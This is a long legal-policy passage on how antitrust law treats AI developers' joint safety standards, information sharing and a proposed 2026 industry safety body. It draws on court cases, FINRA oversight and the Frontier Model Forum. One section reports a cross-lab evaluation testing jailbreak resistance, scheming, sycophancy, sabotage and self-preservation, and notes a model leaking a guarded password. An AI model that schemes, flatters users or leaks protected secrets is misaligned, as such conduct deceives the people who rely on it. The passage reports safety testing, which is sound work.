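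In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court held that the trial court did not need to decide whether the society's ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because the answer could not have helped the society. Under the rule of reason, a court considers only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The society's defence assumed that the ban would protect the public by keeping fees up, so it amounted to an argument that competition itself was harmful. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

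The Court also worried that an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the statute, since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people if made badly. Only Congress could create exceptions, as it had for farm cooperatives and insurance. The Court did not object to an individual client valuing quality over price, or to an individual engineer refusing to quote before understanding the job. Congress had even told federal agencies to hire engineers in much the way the society recommended, but the society had imposed that choice on every client.

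AI developers who said that competition was forcing them to release models too early would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers. They might add that AI is different because it endangers outsiders. Someone harmed in an AI-assisted attack never chose to buy the model, so competition for customers does not protect that person. This is a good argument for regulation, but the engineers could have made it too, since people who drive across a bridge do not hire its designer. The Court considered harm to "the public at large."

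The ruling leaves some room for safety rules that harm competition less. In a footnote, the Court noted that lower courts had upheld marketing restrictions related to a product's safety when those restrictions had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably connected to protecting the public, or to protecting the seller from liability. The engineers could also ask the trial court to approve a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. A common test for dangerous capabilities has a fair chance of fitting this exception, because developers would still compete on price, features and safety. A joint promise to withhold any model that failed the test would be harder to fit, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

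Only five of the eight justices who took part joined this reasoning in full. Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, agreed that the bidding ban was illegal but wanted to leave professions more freedom to adopt ethical rules. The majority's view has lasted. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), an article by two lawyers on the society's own website, notes that the Supreme Court relied on the decision again in *Alston* and repeated that requests for exceptions should go to Congress.

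The same article describes the bidding ban as a per se violation. The opinion is less clear, because the court discusses the rule of reason at length but also finds the ban too plainly anticompetitive to need an elaborate study of the industry. The safety defence would have failed under either approach. Developers who persuade a court to apply the rule of reason to a joint release standard therefore can't expect the court to weigh lives saved against lost sales. They would have to describe a benefit to competition, such as helping customers compare products.

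### A competitor answers a question about boilers

Safety standards often help competition. A buyer who cannot test a boiler can check whether it meets a recognised code, so an unknown manufacturer with a sound product can win customers who have never heard of it. But if customers trust the code, anyone who controls its interpretation can ruin a competitor.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with more than 90,000 members, publishes over 400 codes. Forty-six states had adopted its boiler code, which required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated this market for decades. Its new competitor, Hydrolevel, sold a device that cut off the fuel after a short delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller.

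The Supreme Court described the response in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME about time delays, which they worded to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff routinely passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. He treated the reply as "unofficial", which meant he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. A staff member signed the reply without checking it, and it went out on ASME's stationery.

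According to the reply, a device with a time delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. This reasoning was poor engineering, because a manufacturer can mount the device higher to allow for the delay. In a hypothetical boiler where the water falls one centimetre every ten seconds, a device with a twenty-second delay will cut off the fuel in time if it is mounted two centimetres higher. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

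Hydrolevel learned of the letter several months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. Its complaint went to the same subcommittee, which James now chaired. ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it "confirmed the intent" of the original letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel continued to struggle, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

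The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that ASME itself was liable whether or not James and Hardin had meant to benefit it. Customers had believed the letter because it carried ASME's authority, and ASME had let Hardin interpret its code without "any meaningful safeguards". If ASME were liable only for misconduct it had approved, it would have a reason to avoid finding out what its committees were doing. Lewis Powell objected in dissent that ASME answered at least 20,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to crippling damages. Congress has since limited the damages some standards bodies can face.

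A shared safety body would be in a similar position if a large customer asked it whether an outside developer's new safeguard met the joint standard. The person best qualified to answer might work for a competing developer, and would then have the most to gain from saying no. The body could be liable for a dishonest answer even if nobody else there knew about it. However, the Court noted that it was not considering a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety concerns. A body that could show how independent experts reached the same answer would have a much better defence than ASME did.

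### The steel companies pack a meeting

The National Fire Protection Association had some safeguards when it revised its electrical code in 1980. Expert panels examined proposals, and the association's members, who included firefighters, insurers and manufacturers, then voted on them. Many state and local governments adopted the code as law with little or no change, and many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not meet it. The code approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors, and a manufacturer of plastic conduit wanted the same approval. One panel agreed, so the proposal then needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting.

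Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. The recruits included the wife of a sales director, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell people how to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition. The proposal lost 394 to 390. If all the recruits voted as instructed, it would have passed 390 to 164 without them.

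The plastic manufacturer appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them, and let the vote stand. The manufacturer then sued under Section 1. The jury accepted that Allied Tube had broken no association rule and had acted at least partly out of a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. That concern had a scientific basis, because the plastic might give off toxic fumes if a tall building caught fire. The jury still found an unreasonable restraint of trade and awarded $3.8 million, tripled by law to $11.4 million. Within a few years the association had approved plastic conduit, first for low buildings and then for all buildings.

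That verdict shows that sincere safety concerns may not protect a company from antitrust liability. Allied Tube's fears about fire were partly honest, but it decided the matter by buying votes rather than by presenting evidence. The Supreme Court observed that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain products. Most lower courts nevertheless apply the rule of reason to such standards, because a standard can help competition if it rests on objective expert judgment and a procedure that interested members cannot bias. Courts scrutinize agreements to enforce a standard more strictly than agreements to adopt one. A shared safety body that punished developers for releasing models would therefore take a greater legal risk than one that only published a recommended test.

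### Joint petitions to the government

Allied Tube's main defence in the Supreme Court was that it had been trying to influence the law. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965, competitors may jointly ask for a law or other official action, even one that would hurt their rivals. In the 1961 case, railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws against the trucking industry. The Court held that the Sherman Act regulates business and not politics, so the campaign was immune even though the railroads wanted to damage competitors and had used deceptive methods.

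Competitors who ask the government for a rule are not liable for its effects if the government adopts it. They are also not liable for harm their campaign causes, such as truckers losing customers because of bad publicity, if that harm is incidental to a valid effort to influence officials. This protection does not cover a sham, in which companies pretend to seek official action they do not want.

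Allied Tube argued that governments copied the electrical code so routinely that changing the code was the best way to change the law. The Court thought this argument had "some force" but rejected it by seven votes to two. No government had given the association official authority, and its voters included companies that stood to profit from the result. The Court called the vote-packing "commercial activity with a political impact." If hoping to change the law were enough for immunity, competitors could fix a price as long as they planned to recommend it to a regulator. The damages covered only sales lost because the code itself put customers off plastic conduit, not sales lost because governments adopted it.

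Byron White, dissenting, feared that the ruling would expose people who write useful safety codes to antitrust suits. The majority replied that it had ruled only on companies that had a financial interest and took part in the decision. Steel producers could still present accurate scientific evidence to the association and lobby state governments with full immunity.

AI developers can therefore ask Congress together for a mandatory release threshold, and they would not be liable for the effects of the resulting law. But if they agreed to follow the same threshold in the meantime, hoping that Congress would copy it, that hope would not make their agreement immune. The doctrine also would not protect a coordinated pause meant to alarm politicians into acting. The Court gave a joint restriction on output meant to "spur legislative action" as an example of conduct that should not be immune. *What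 Encompasses Petitioning?*, a chapter on the limits of the doctrine, cites a case in which private trial lawyers boycotted the District of Columbia to get higher rates. The doctrine did not protect their boycott, even though they wanted something from a government.

### How the SEC supervises FINRA

Stockbrokers also have common rules, but a federal agency can reject them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, and SAFA's planners reportedly want to model their body on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* requires a securities association that wants this role to apply to the SEC, which publishes a notice of the application and lets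 interested people comment.

FINRA also has to send proposed rule changes to the SEC. According to FINRA, the SEC generally has up to 240 days after publishing a proposal to approve or disapprove it. More important changes normally have to wait for the SEC's decision, but some changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2019), for example, covers an update to FINRA's manual that mentions a new subsidiary.

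The SEC does not always approve FINRA's rule changes quickly. In January 2026 FINRA proposed changes to its rules on underwriting terms and on private placements, which are sales of securities to selected investors. Three months later, in an *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026), the SEC opened a formal process to decide whether to approve the changes. This is not a rejection, but it means FINRA cannot put the changes into effect just because its members want them.

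People outside FINRA can also object at an earlier stage. In *Regulatory Notice 18-23* (2018), on its membership application rules, FINRA invited comments from all interested parties and promised to publish them on its website. Libra's founders published their admission criteria in 2019, but no public authority had to approve them before they took effect.

People disciplined by a self-regulator can ask the SEC to review the decision, and about 25 a year do, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Wants Tips to Simplify Broker Discipline Challenges* (2025).

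### When securities law displaces antitrust law

Congress sometimes explicitly exempts conduct from antitrust law. If a regulatory law does not address antitrust, a court may still find that the two conflict too severely for both to apply. The Supreme Court developed this doctrine, called implied immunity, largely in securities cases.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had cut off the private wires that a securities dealer relied on for his business, without notice or a hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *"Clear Incompatibility" Between Antitrust and Securities Laws Implies Antitrust Immunity* explains that the exchange was not immune because the SEC could not review how it applied its rules in a particular case. An antitrust suit therefore could not conflict with the agency's work, and without one nobody would have checked whether the exchange had treated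 the dealer fairly.

The exchange won *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), even though its members had fixed their commissions on trades below $500,000, which was much closer to classic cartel conduct. The SEC had direct power over those commissions and had actively reviewed them for 15 years. If antitrust law had also applied, brokers could have been liable for charging rates that their regulator had allowed. The SEC was by then ending fixed commissions, but the Court still upheld immunity because the agency could bring them back under certain conditions.

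The Court extended this reasoning in *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007). Sixty investors had sued ten investment banks over the sale of new shares in several hundred technology companies. They said the banks had agreed to sell popular shares only to customers who would buy more later at rising prices, pay excessive commissions or take less attractive shares as well. The Court found the banks immune after considering four factors:

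1. The SEC had legal authority to supervise the conduct.
2. It actually used that authority.
3. Applying both sets of laws created a risk of conflicting requirements.
4. The conduct was central to the market that securities law regulates.

The conflict was the hardest to establish, because the investors said that the SEC had already disapproved of these practices. But banks have to talk to one another and to investors when they sell new shares jointly, and the lawful discussions are hard to distinguish from the unlawful ones. The Court feared that juries without expert knowledge would reach inconsistent verdicts and deter banks from useful cooperation. Antitrust suits were also less necessary, since the SEC enforced its own rules and investors could claim damages under securities law. Clarence Thomas dissented, pointing out that the main securities statutes expressly preserve other legal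 remedies.

Frontier AI developers could face the same problem as the banks, because a jury might find their discussions of test results suspicious. But they could not rely on *Credit Suisse* to protect a body they had set up by contract, because no regulatory law would give an agency authority over the body's standards. Official goodwill would not protect them either, as American car makers learned with smog devices.

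### Dentists without a supervisor

State governments can also shield anticompetitive conduct from federal antitrust law, under the doctrine of state-action immunity. North Carolina's dental board had a better claim to official status than any industry association, because state law made it the agency that regulated dentistry. But six of its eight members had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists.

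Non-dentists in the state had started whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained, and the board sent at least 47 letters ordering providers and manufacturers to stop, often with a warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. State law did not mention teeth whitening. The letters led people without a dental licence to stop offering the service, and the FTC then brought a case against the board for excluding them from the market.

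In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the FTC. Because practising dentists controlled the board, it could be immune from antitrust law only if the state had clearly adopted a policy of limiting competition and had actively supervised how the board carried it out. The board did not argue that the state had supervised it. The Court thought that people who regulate their own competitors may confuse their own interests with the public's, whatever their official title, though it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

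Active supervision always requires a supervisor who reviews the substance of a decision, has the power to veto or change it, and is not an active participant in the market. The state must also have made a decision, since the "mere potential for state supervision" does not count. The U.S. Department of Justice said in its brief that the purpose is to protect only conduct that "disinterested public officials" have approved.

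This test is stricter than the one the Court has sometimes applied to federal regulation. In a 1975 case about mutual funds, the Court granted implied immunity partly because the SEC had accepted the funds' own restrictions for more than three decades, although the SEC had never written rules about them. Developers who shared an AI release standard would get no such protection from state officials who merely left it alone, however long they did so. For immunity through a state such as California, an official there would have to examine the standard and decide whether to allow it.

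### A checklist for a shared safety body

No court has combined these cases into a single test, but a shared safety body could use them as a checklist:

- **Open process:** Outsiders should see a proposed standard, and be able to comment, before it takes effect. Hydrolevel did not know about the letter that was costing it customers until months after ASME sent it.
- **Balanced votes:** Companies that would profit from a decision should not control it. The rules should also stop them from recruiting a majority, as the steel companies did.
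- **Technical reasons:** The body should publish reasons that an outside expert can check. An independent engineer could have spotted the mistake about time delays quickly.
- **Appeal:** A company that loses should get notice, a hearing and a decision from someone who was not involved the first time. The dealer in *Silver* got no hearing, and Hydrolevel's complaint went back to James.
- **Public authority:** An official with no stake in the market should review important decisions and be able to overrule them.

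FINRA has most of these protections. It invites comments and must explain the basis and purpose of its proposed rules to the SEC, which hears appeals and can reject rules. Balance is the weakest protection, because the Exchange Act guarantees only a minimum of outside representation on a securities association's board. Brokers can therefore have considerable influence over what FINRA proposes, but the SEC's power to reject rules limits the effect of that influence.

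An industry body can adopt the first four items in its own rules, which would improve its chances under the rule of reason. But if its members control those rules, they can change them when a decision goes against them. They cannot give themselves the fifth item. Hiring a retired judge or inviting a government observer might improve their decisions, but neither person would have the legal power to overrule them on the public's behalf. Without an authority that has this power, even a body with excellent procedures remains a group of competitors that has to defend each agreement in court.

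### Whether supervision only moves the problem

A public authority can end up serving the industry it supervises, which is known as regulatory capture. In his dissent in the dental case, Samuel Alito argued that industries can capture an agency in many ways, so it made little sense to look only at whether practitioners sat on the board.

In *Gordon*, the SEC had for years approved of brokers fixing their commissions, which antitrust law would normally have condemned without further inquiry. Because the SEC supervised the commissions, investors who had paid them could not recover damages. Weak supervision can in that respect leave customers worse off than no supervision, since they can sue an unsupervised cartel.

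This is a serious objection to immunity but a weaker one to supervision, because Congress can provide supervision without immunity. When it reformed telecommunications regulation in 1996, it stated that the antitrust laws would continue to apply. It could likewise let an agency reject a joint release standard while still allowing excluded developers to sue. Participating developers would then get less protection in return for accepting supervision, and some might prefer to have no joint standard.

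Supervision also gives outsiders a way to reverse a bad rule. Congress and the SEC eventually ended fixed commissions across the whole market. If an unsupervised private body adopted a self-serving release threshold, an outside developer would have to persuade the members to change it or pay for a lawsuit that could take years.

Capture may be harder to avoid in AI than in stockbroking because the companies have so much of the expertise. Allied Tube told the Supreme Court that state and local governments relied on the electrical code because they lacked the resources and technical knowledge to second-guess it. An agency that could not test frontier models itself would depend on the shared safety body in the same way. It might have the legal power to veto a release threshold but be unable to tell whether it was too strict or too lax. To review the substance of a standard, the agency would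 need its own evaluators and access to models before their release.

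## How AI developers already share safety findings

Frontier AI developers have begun sharing safety findings without supervision by a public agency. Six companies exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Neither arrangement sets a joint release standard, so the antitrust risk comes from what competitors learn about one another.

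### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Three of these companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning SAFA. The forum is a non-profit that is funded by its members' fees and does not lobby, according to its *Our mission*. Each member has one representative on the board, and most of these representatives work on policy or public affairs, according to the job titles in the forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). That lowers the antitrust risk a little, because people who don't set prices or launch dates are less likely to discuss them.

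To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of working on safety, and intends to contribute. The forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A start-up could therefore qualify with a model that trails OpenAI's latest one but beats every model that was already widely deployed a year ago.

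These criteria suit the forum's purpose better than Libra's $1 billion minimum market value suited a payment network. But a "track record of safety" is a matter of judgment, and an applicant's competitors sit on the board. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. A non-member might complain of exclusion if members got important warnings that it could not get elsewhere. In February 2026 the forum announced that it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI developers.

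### What the 2025 agreement covers

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing what its developer tried to prevent.
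- **Threats:** attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission, and information about who might be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Capabilities are the most commercially sensitive category, because a dangerous ability can also be a selling point. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to criminals and also to security companies, which will pay for it. A developer that warns its competitors about this ability also tells them something about its product.

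Members may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving their tests, strengthening their safeguards or preparing for incidents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The restriction should keep a competitor's test results away from the sales department. It is harder to enforce among engineers, who will still remember what they learned when they return to product work.

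By early 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* also describes new test data, which this sharing helped produce, for biological and cyber requests that could have either harmless or dangerous uses.

The forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but its public accounts of the agreement do not describe who may join a discussion, whether a lawyer has to attend or how the staff remove commercial details from a report. In 2025, Felstead found very few public details about the mechanism. The narrow categories and limits on use are sensible precautions, but outsiders can't tell how well they work.

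Some of the forum's other work comes closer to common rules. In March 2025 it proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those developers should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. In May 2025 it described an emerging industry consensus on the thresholds at which a model's biological capabilities might call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Each member can still decide for itself what to do about these thresholds, so they are not yet a joint release standard.

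### Two companies test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their joint evaluation in the summer of 2025 and published the results on August 27. Each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards around their models so they would not interfere with the tests.

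Neither company's models did best on all of OpenAI's tests. When OpenAI's researchers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it, both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more things up. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal.

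Anthropic examined whether OpenAI's models would help with misuse, flatter users, sabotage work or try to preserve themselves. It found no serious misalignment in any of them, and o3 behaved best. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests, including requests for detailed instructions on making drugs.

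OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions from its results, because each company knew its own models better and the tests were deliberately difficult. It also published examples of failures. In one, Opus 4 correctly identified an attempt to steal a password, then revealed the password while explaining its refusal to share it. A competitor can learn more from such an example than from a score, because the example shows what went wrong.

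The exercise carried little antitrust risk. The models were already on sale, so customers could run similar tests, although without the relaxed safeguards. Both companies published their findings, which gave buyers and other developers the same information. Neither company promised to change or delay a product because of the results.

The companies did not test unreleased models. Felstead suggested in 2026 that this was "potentially" because they feared regulatory scrutiny, but neither company is known to have confirmed it. OpenAI's description of the exercise's design does not mention antitrust. The companies may instead have wanted to protect trade secrets or avoid testing models that were still changing.

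OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before it published the results. If Anthropic had tested GPT-5 too, it would have learned about its competitor's most important new product before customers did.

### Sharing evidence of distillation

Distillation is training one AI model on the answers of another, usually more capable one. Many developers do this legitimately with their own models. But a company can also send huge numbers of questions to a competitor's model, in violation of the competitor's terms of service, and use the answers to build a cheaper imitation. The imitation gains many of the original's abilities without its safeguards.

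OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have accused Chinese companies of copying their models on a large scale. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect copying attempts.

Sharing could help because each developer sees only part of the activity. Suppose a company spreads its questions across thousands of accounts at three developers, so that no account looks unusual. If the developers compared the accounts' network addresses, they might find that one company controlled them all. They could also compare hashed prompts, codes that show whether two developers received the same question without revealing its text. Just Security cites a proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to share this kind of information.

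The cooperation was still limited two months later. Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee on June 4 that antitrust law had forced members to take a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Members had not discussed how to counter it, according to the transcript published by Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Meserole thought copying had helped foreign developers cut the American lead to about four to six months, from between 12 and 18.

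The distinction between identifying distillation and countering it makes legal sense. A developer that receives a list of suspicious accounts can investigate them and decide for itself whether to close them. If all the developers agreed to refuse service to the same customer, that customer could call it a group boycott. The developers could reply that the customer had broken their terms of service, but they might have to prove it. An agreement to offer new models only to trusted customers for the first few months would be riskier still, because it would limit supply to everyone else.

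Meserole's testimony is good evidence that antitrust concerns limited these discussions, since he runs the body where they took place. It does not show that the discussions would have been illegal, and he mentioned no objection from an authority. In his written evidence, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clearer guidance on export controls as well as antitrust, so competition law was not the only legal uncertainty.

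Lawyers disagree about how far antitrust law lets AI developers cooperate on safety. The Just Security article calls antitrust fears a "central factor" in deterring such cooperation, though it says commercial pressure and personal rivalries may matter too. People who helped develop a bill to protect safety cooperation wrote it, so they have a reason to stress the obstacle. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can already do more together than the debate suggests. Both views could be right if company lawyers are stopping conversations that a court would allow.

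### How US law treats information exchange

In *United States v. Container Corp. of America* (1969), the Supreme Court considered the exchange of price information among 18 makers of cardboard boxes that together supplied about 90% of the market in the southeastern United States. When one company asked another what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, it usually got an answer and was expected to answer similar requests. The companies remained free to set their own prices.

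The Court still found a violation of Section 1. Boxes from different makers were much the same, so buyers chose mainly on price. A seller that knew its competitor's price could match it instead of bidding low to be safe. Prices had been falling, but the Court concluded that the exchanges had kept them from falling as freely as they might have.

The Court later made clear in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) that such exchanges are not illegal per se. It observed that they can make markets more competitive, and that their effect depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the kind of information. Lower courts also ask how old and how specific the information is, and whether customers can see it. A plaintiff may also use an exchange as evidence that the companies secretly agreed on something else.

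Unlike cardboard boxes, AI models vary a great deal in quality, so knowing a competitor's test score doesn't tell a company what to charge. This helps the developers under antitrust law. But there are few leading developers, and they compete heavily to release a better model first.

Companies once had a fairly precise guide to safe exchanges. In policy statements from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the FTC said that they would not normally challenge an exchange of price or cost data that met these conditions:

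- A third party collected the data.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five companies contributed to each published statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it.
- Nobody could work out an individual company's figures from the results.

The statements were about health care, but companies in other industries followed them too. The Justice Department withdrew them in February 2023 and the FTC did so that July, well before the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration. Justice Department officials argued that modern data analysis could make old or combined figures far more revealing than they had been in the 1990s. An exchange that meets the old conditions may still be legal, but companies can no longer count on the agencies not to challenge it.

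### How EU law treats commercially sensitive information

In Europe, the main question is whether an exchange reduces uncertainty about what competitors will do. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat information as commercially sensitive if it can influence another company's strategy. They list exchanges about prices, production plans and future product characteristics that matter to consumers as examples that may restrict competition by object. Technical details can also qualify, as they did when German car makers exchanged figures for their AdBlue tanks.

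A single conversation between competitors may be enough to break EU competition law. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators that had met once to discuss cutting their payments to dealers, the EU Court of Justice held that authorities may presume a company takes account of what it learns from a competitor, as long as it stays in the market. The presumption applies even if the company reveals nothing in return. A developer that receives a competitor's launch plan by email should therefore reply clearly that it does not want such information, and keep a record of the reply.

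In 2024 the same court held that Portuguese banks telling one another about planned changes to their lending margins could be a restriction by object, even without a wider cartel. Exchanging public information carries much less risk, but information counts as public only if customers and other competitors can obtain it as easily as the companies exchanging it. The published results of the OpenAI and Anthropic tests would probably meet that condition.

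This focus on uncertainty is a problem for AI safety. A developer may rush its testing because it fears that a competitor is about to release a better model. If it learned that the competitor's model had failed a safety test and needed three more months of work, it could spend longer on its own testing. People worried about dangerous AI would welcome that, but a competition authority might see a company that no longer had to hurry and customers who had to wait longer for a better product.

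### From a vulnerability report to a release date

Courts have yet to apply these rules to AI evaluation results, but the older cases suggest a rough order of risk:

| Information | What a competitor could learn | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability report | How to protect its own models | Low |
| A past test score for a model already on sale | How the two products compare, which customers can often test for themselves | Low |
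| An unreleased model's capability | That the model exists, how strong it is and perhaps how soon it will go on sale | Moderate to high |
| A planned release date | How long it can wait before launching or improving its own model | High |

Vulnerability reports are the easiest safety findings to defend under antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing about cybersecurity, because technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans. Details of a jailbreak that works on several companies' models are similarly technical. But a report should not mention that the affected model is due for release in May, since other developers don't need the date to fix their own models.

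Information about an unreleased model's capabilities is the hardest to classify, because it may be both the most useful warning and a valuable commercial secret. The antitrust risk depends partly on how much the developer reveals. Disclosing that a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus lets competitors know what to test for, while sending them the model's full results in coding, mathematics and biology also lets them judge how good the product will be.

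Such a result is less sensitive if the developer waits to share it until its model is on sale, because competitors then learn nothing about the launch from it. But if the developer finds a dangerous ability in March and waits to share the finding until it releases the model with new safeguards in June, a competitor could release a similar model in April without knowing what to look for. Delay therefore works well for research on past models but badly for urgent warnings.

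Aggregation, or combining several companies' results, hides individual figures but may also hide the danger. Suppose six developers test their unreleased models for help with biological weapons. Five models score 30 out of 100 and the sixth scores 90, so the average is 40. If each score counts equally, no company accounts for more than 17% of the average, well within the old 25% limit. But the average doesn't show that one model scored three times as high as the others. With only two developers, each could work out the other's score from the average and its own.

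An independent recipient can pass on the warning without the commercial details. The developer of the sixth model could send its full results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that already has voluntary arrangements with many developers. The center could advise the others to test for the same ability, without naming the model or saying when it might go on sale. The field has so few companies that some might guess the source, but they would learn much less than they would from the full results.

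The recipient has to be independent in practice. The Frontier Model Forum's staff could serve as the recipient if the Forum's rules stopped them from showing raw results to its members, whose representatives make up its board. A middleman that passes on everything it receives offers little protection, as the Justice Department's case against Agri Stats shows. The recipient would also have to do no more than warn the other developers. If it told them to hold back their models until the first developer was ready, it would be coordinating their releases.

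## The 2026 plan for a joint AI standards body and the lawsuit over a slowdown

In September 2026, the heads of four frontier AI developers publicly discussed whether the industry should slow down. Three of the companies were already in private talks about a shared safety body. Within a week, subscribers to their products sued all four under Section 1.

### From Hassabis's proposal to Amodei's essay

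Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI on July 14. According to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, he wanted to model it on FINRA instead of creating a new federal agency. The SEC oversees FINRA, so Hassabis's model included a public supervisor.

In the same month, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Huamani reports that they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. A company that slows down alone loses customers without making the public much safer, so a coordinated slowdown appeals to people worried about AI.

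On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for "industry-wide coordination", as quoted in Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*, to slow the advance of AI while safety measures caught up. He recognized the antitrust problem and wrote that the US government could help by mediating between the companies, or at least by enabling them to talk. To enable the talks, the government would not have to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

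OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, SpaceXAI chief executive Elon Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals that day, according to Huamani. None of their responses was a contract, and the lawsuit depends largely on what they were agreeing to.

On September 14, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The next day, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, confirmed the talks had been going on for several weeks, so they began before Amodei published his essay.

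The companies had little reason to expect a waiver soon. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had said at a recent hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

### What SAFA would do

The plan for SAFA became public on September 24 in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

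A detailed Chinese summary of that report, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four main functions:

- **Testing:** SAFA would support tests by third parties before a developer deploys a model.
- **Incidents:** It would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents.
- **Existing promises:** It would specify how developers should put their earlier voluntary safety commitments into practice.
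- **Auditors:** It would set the qualifications for independent auditors and the firms they work for.

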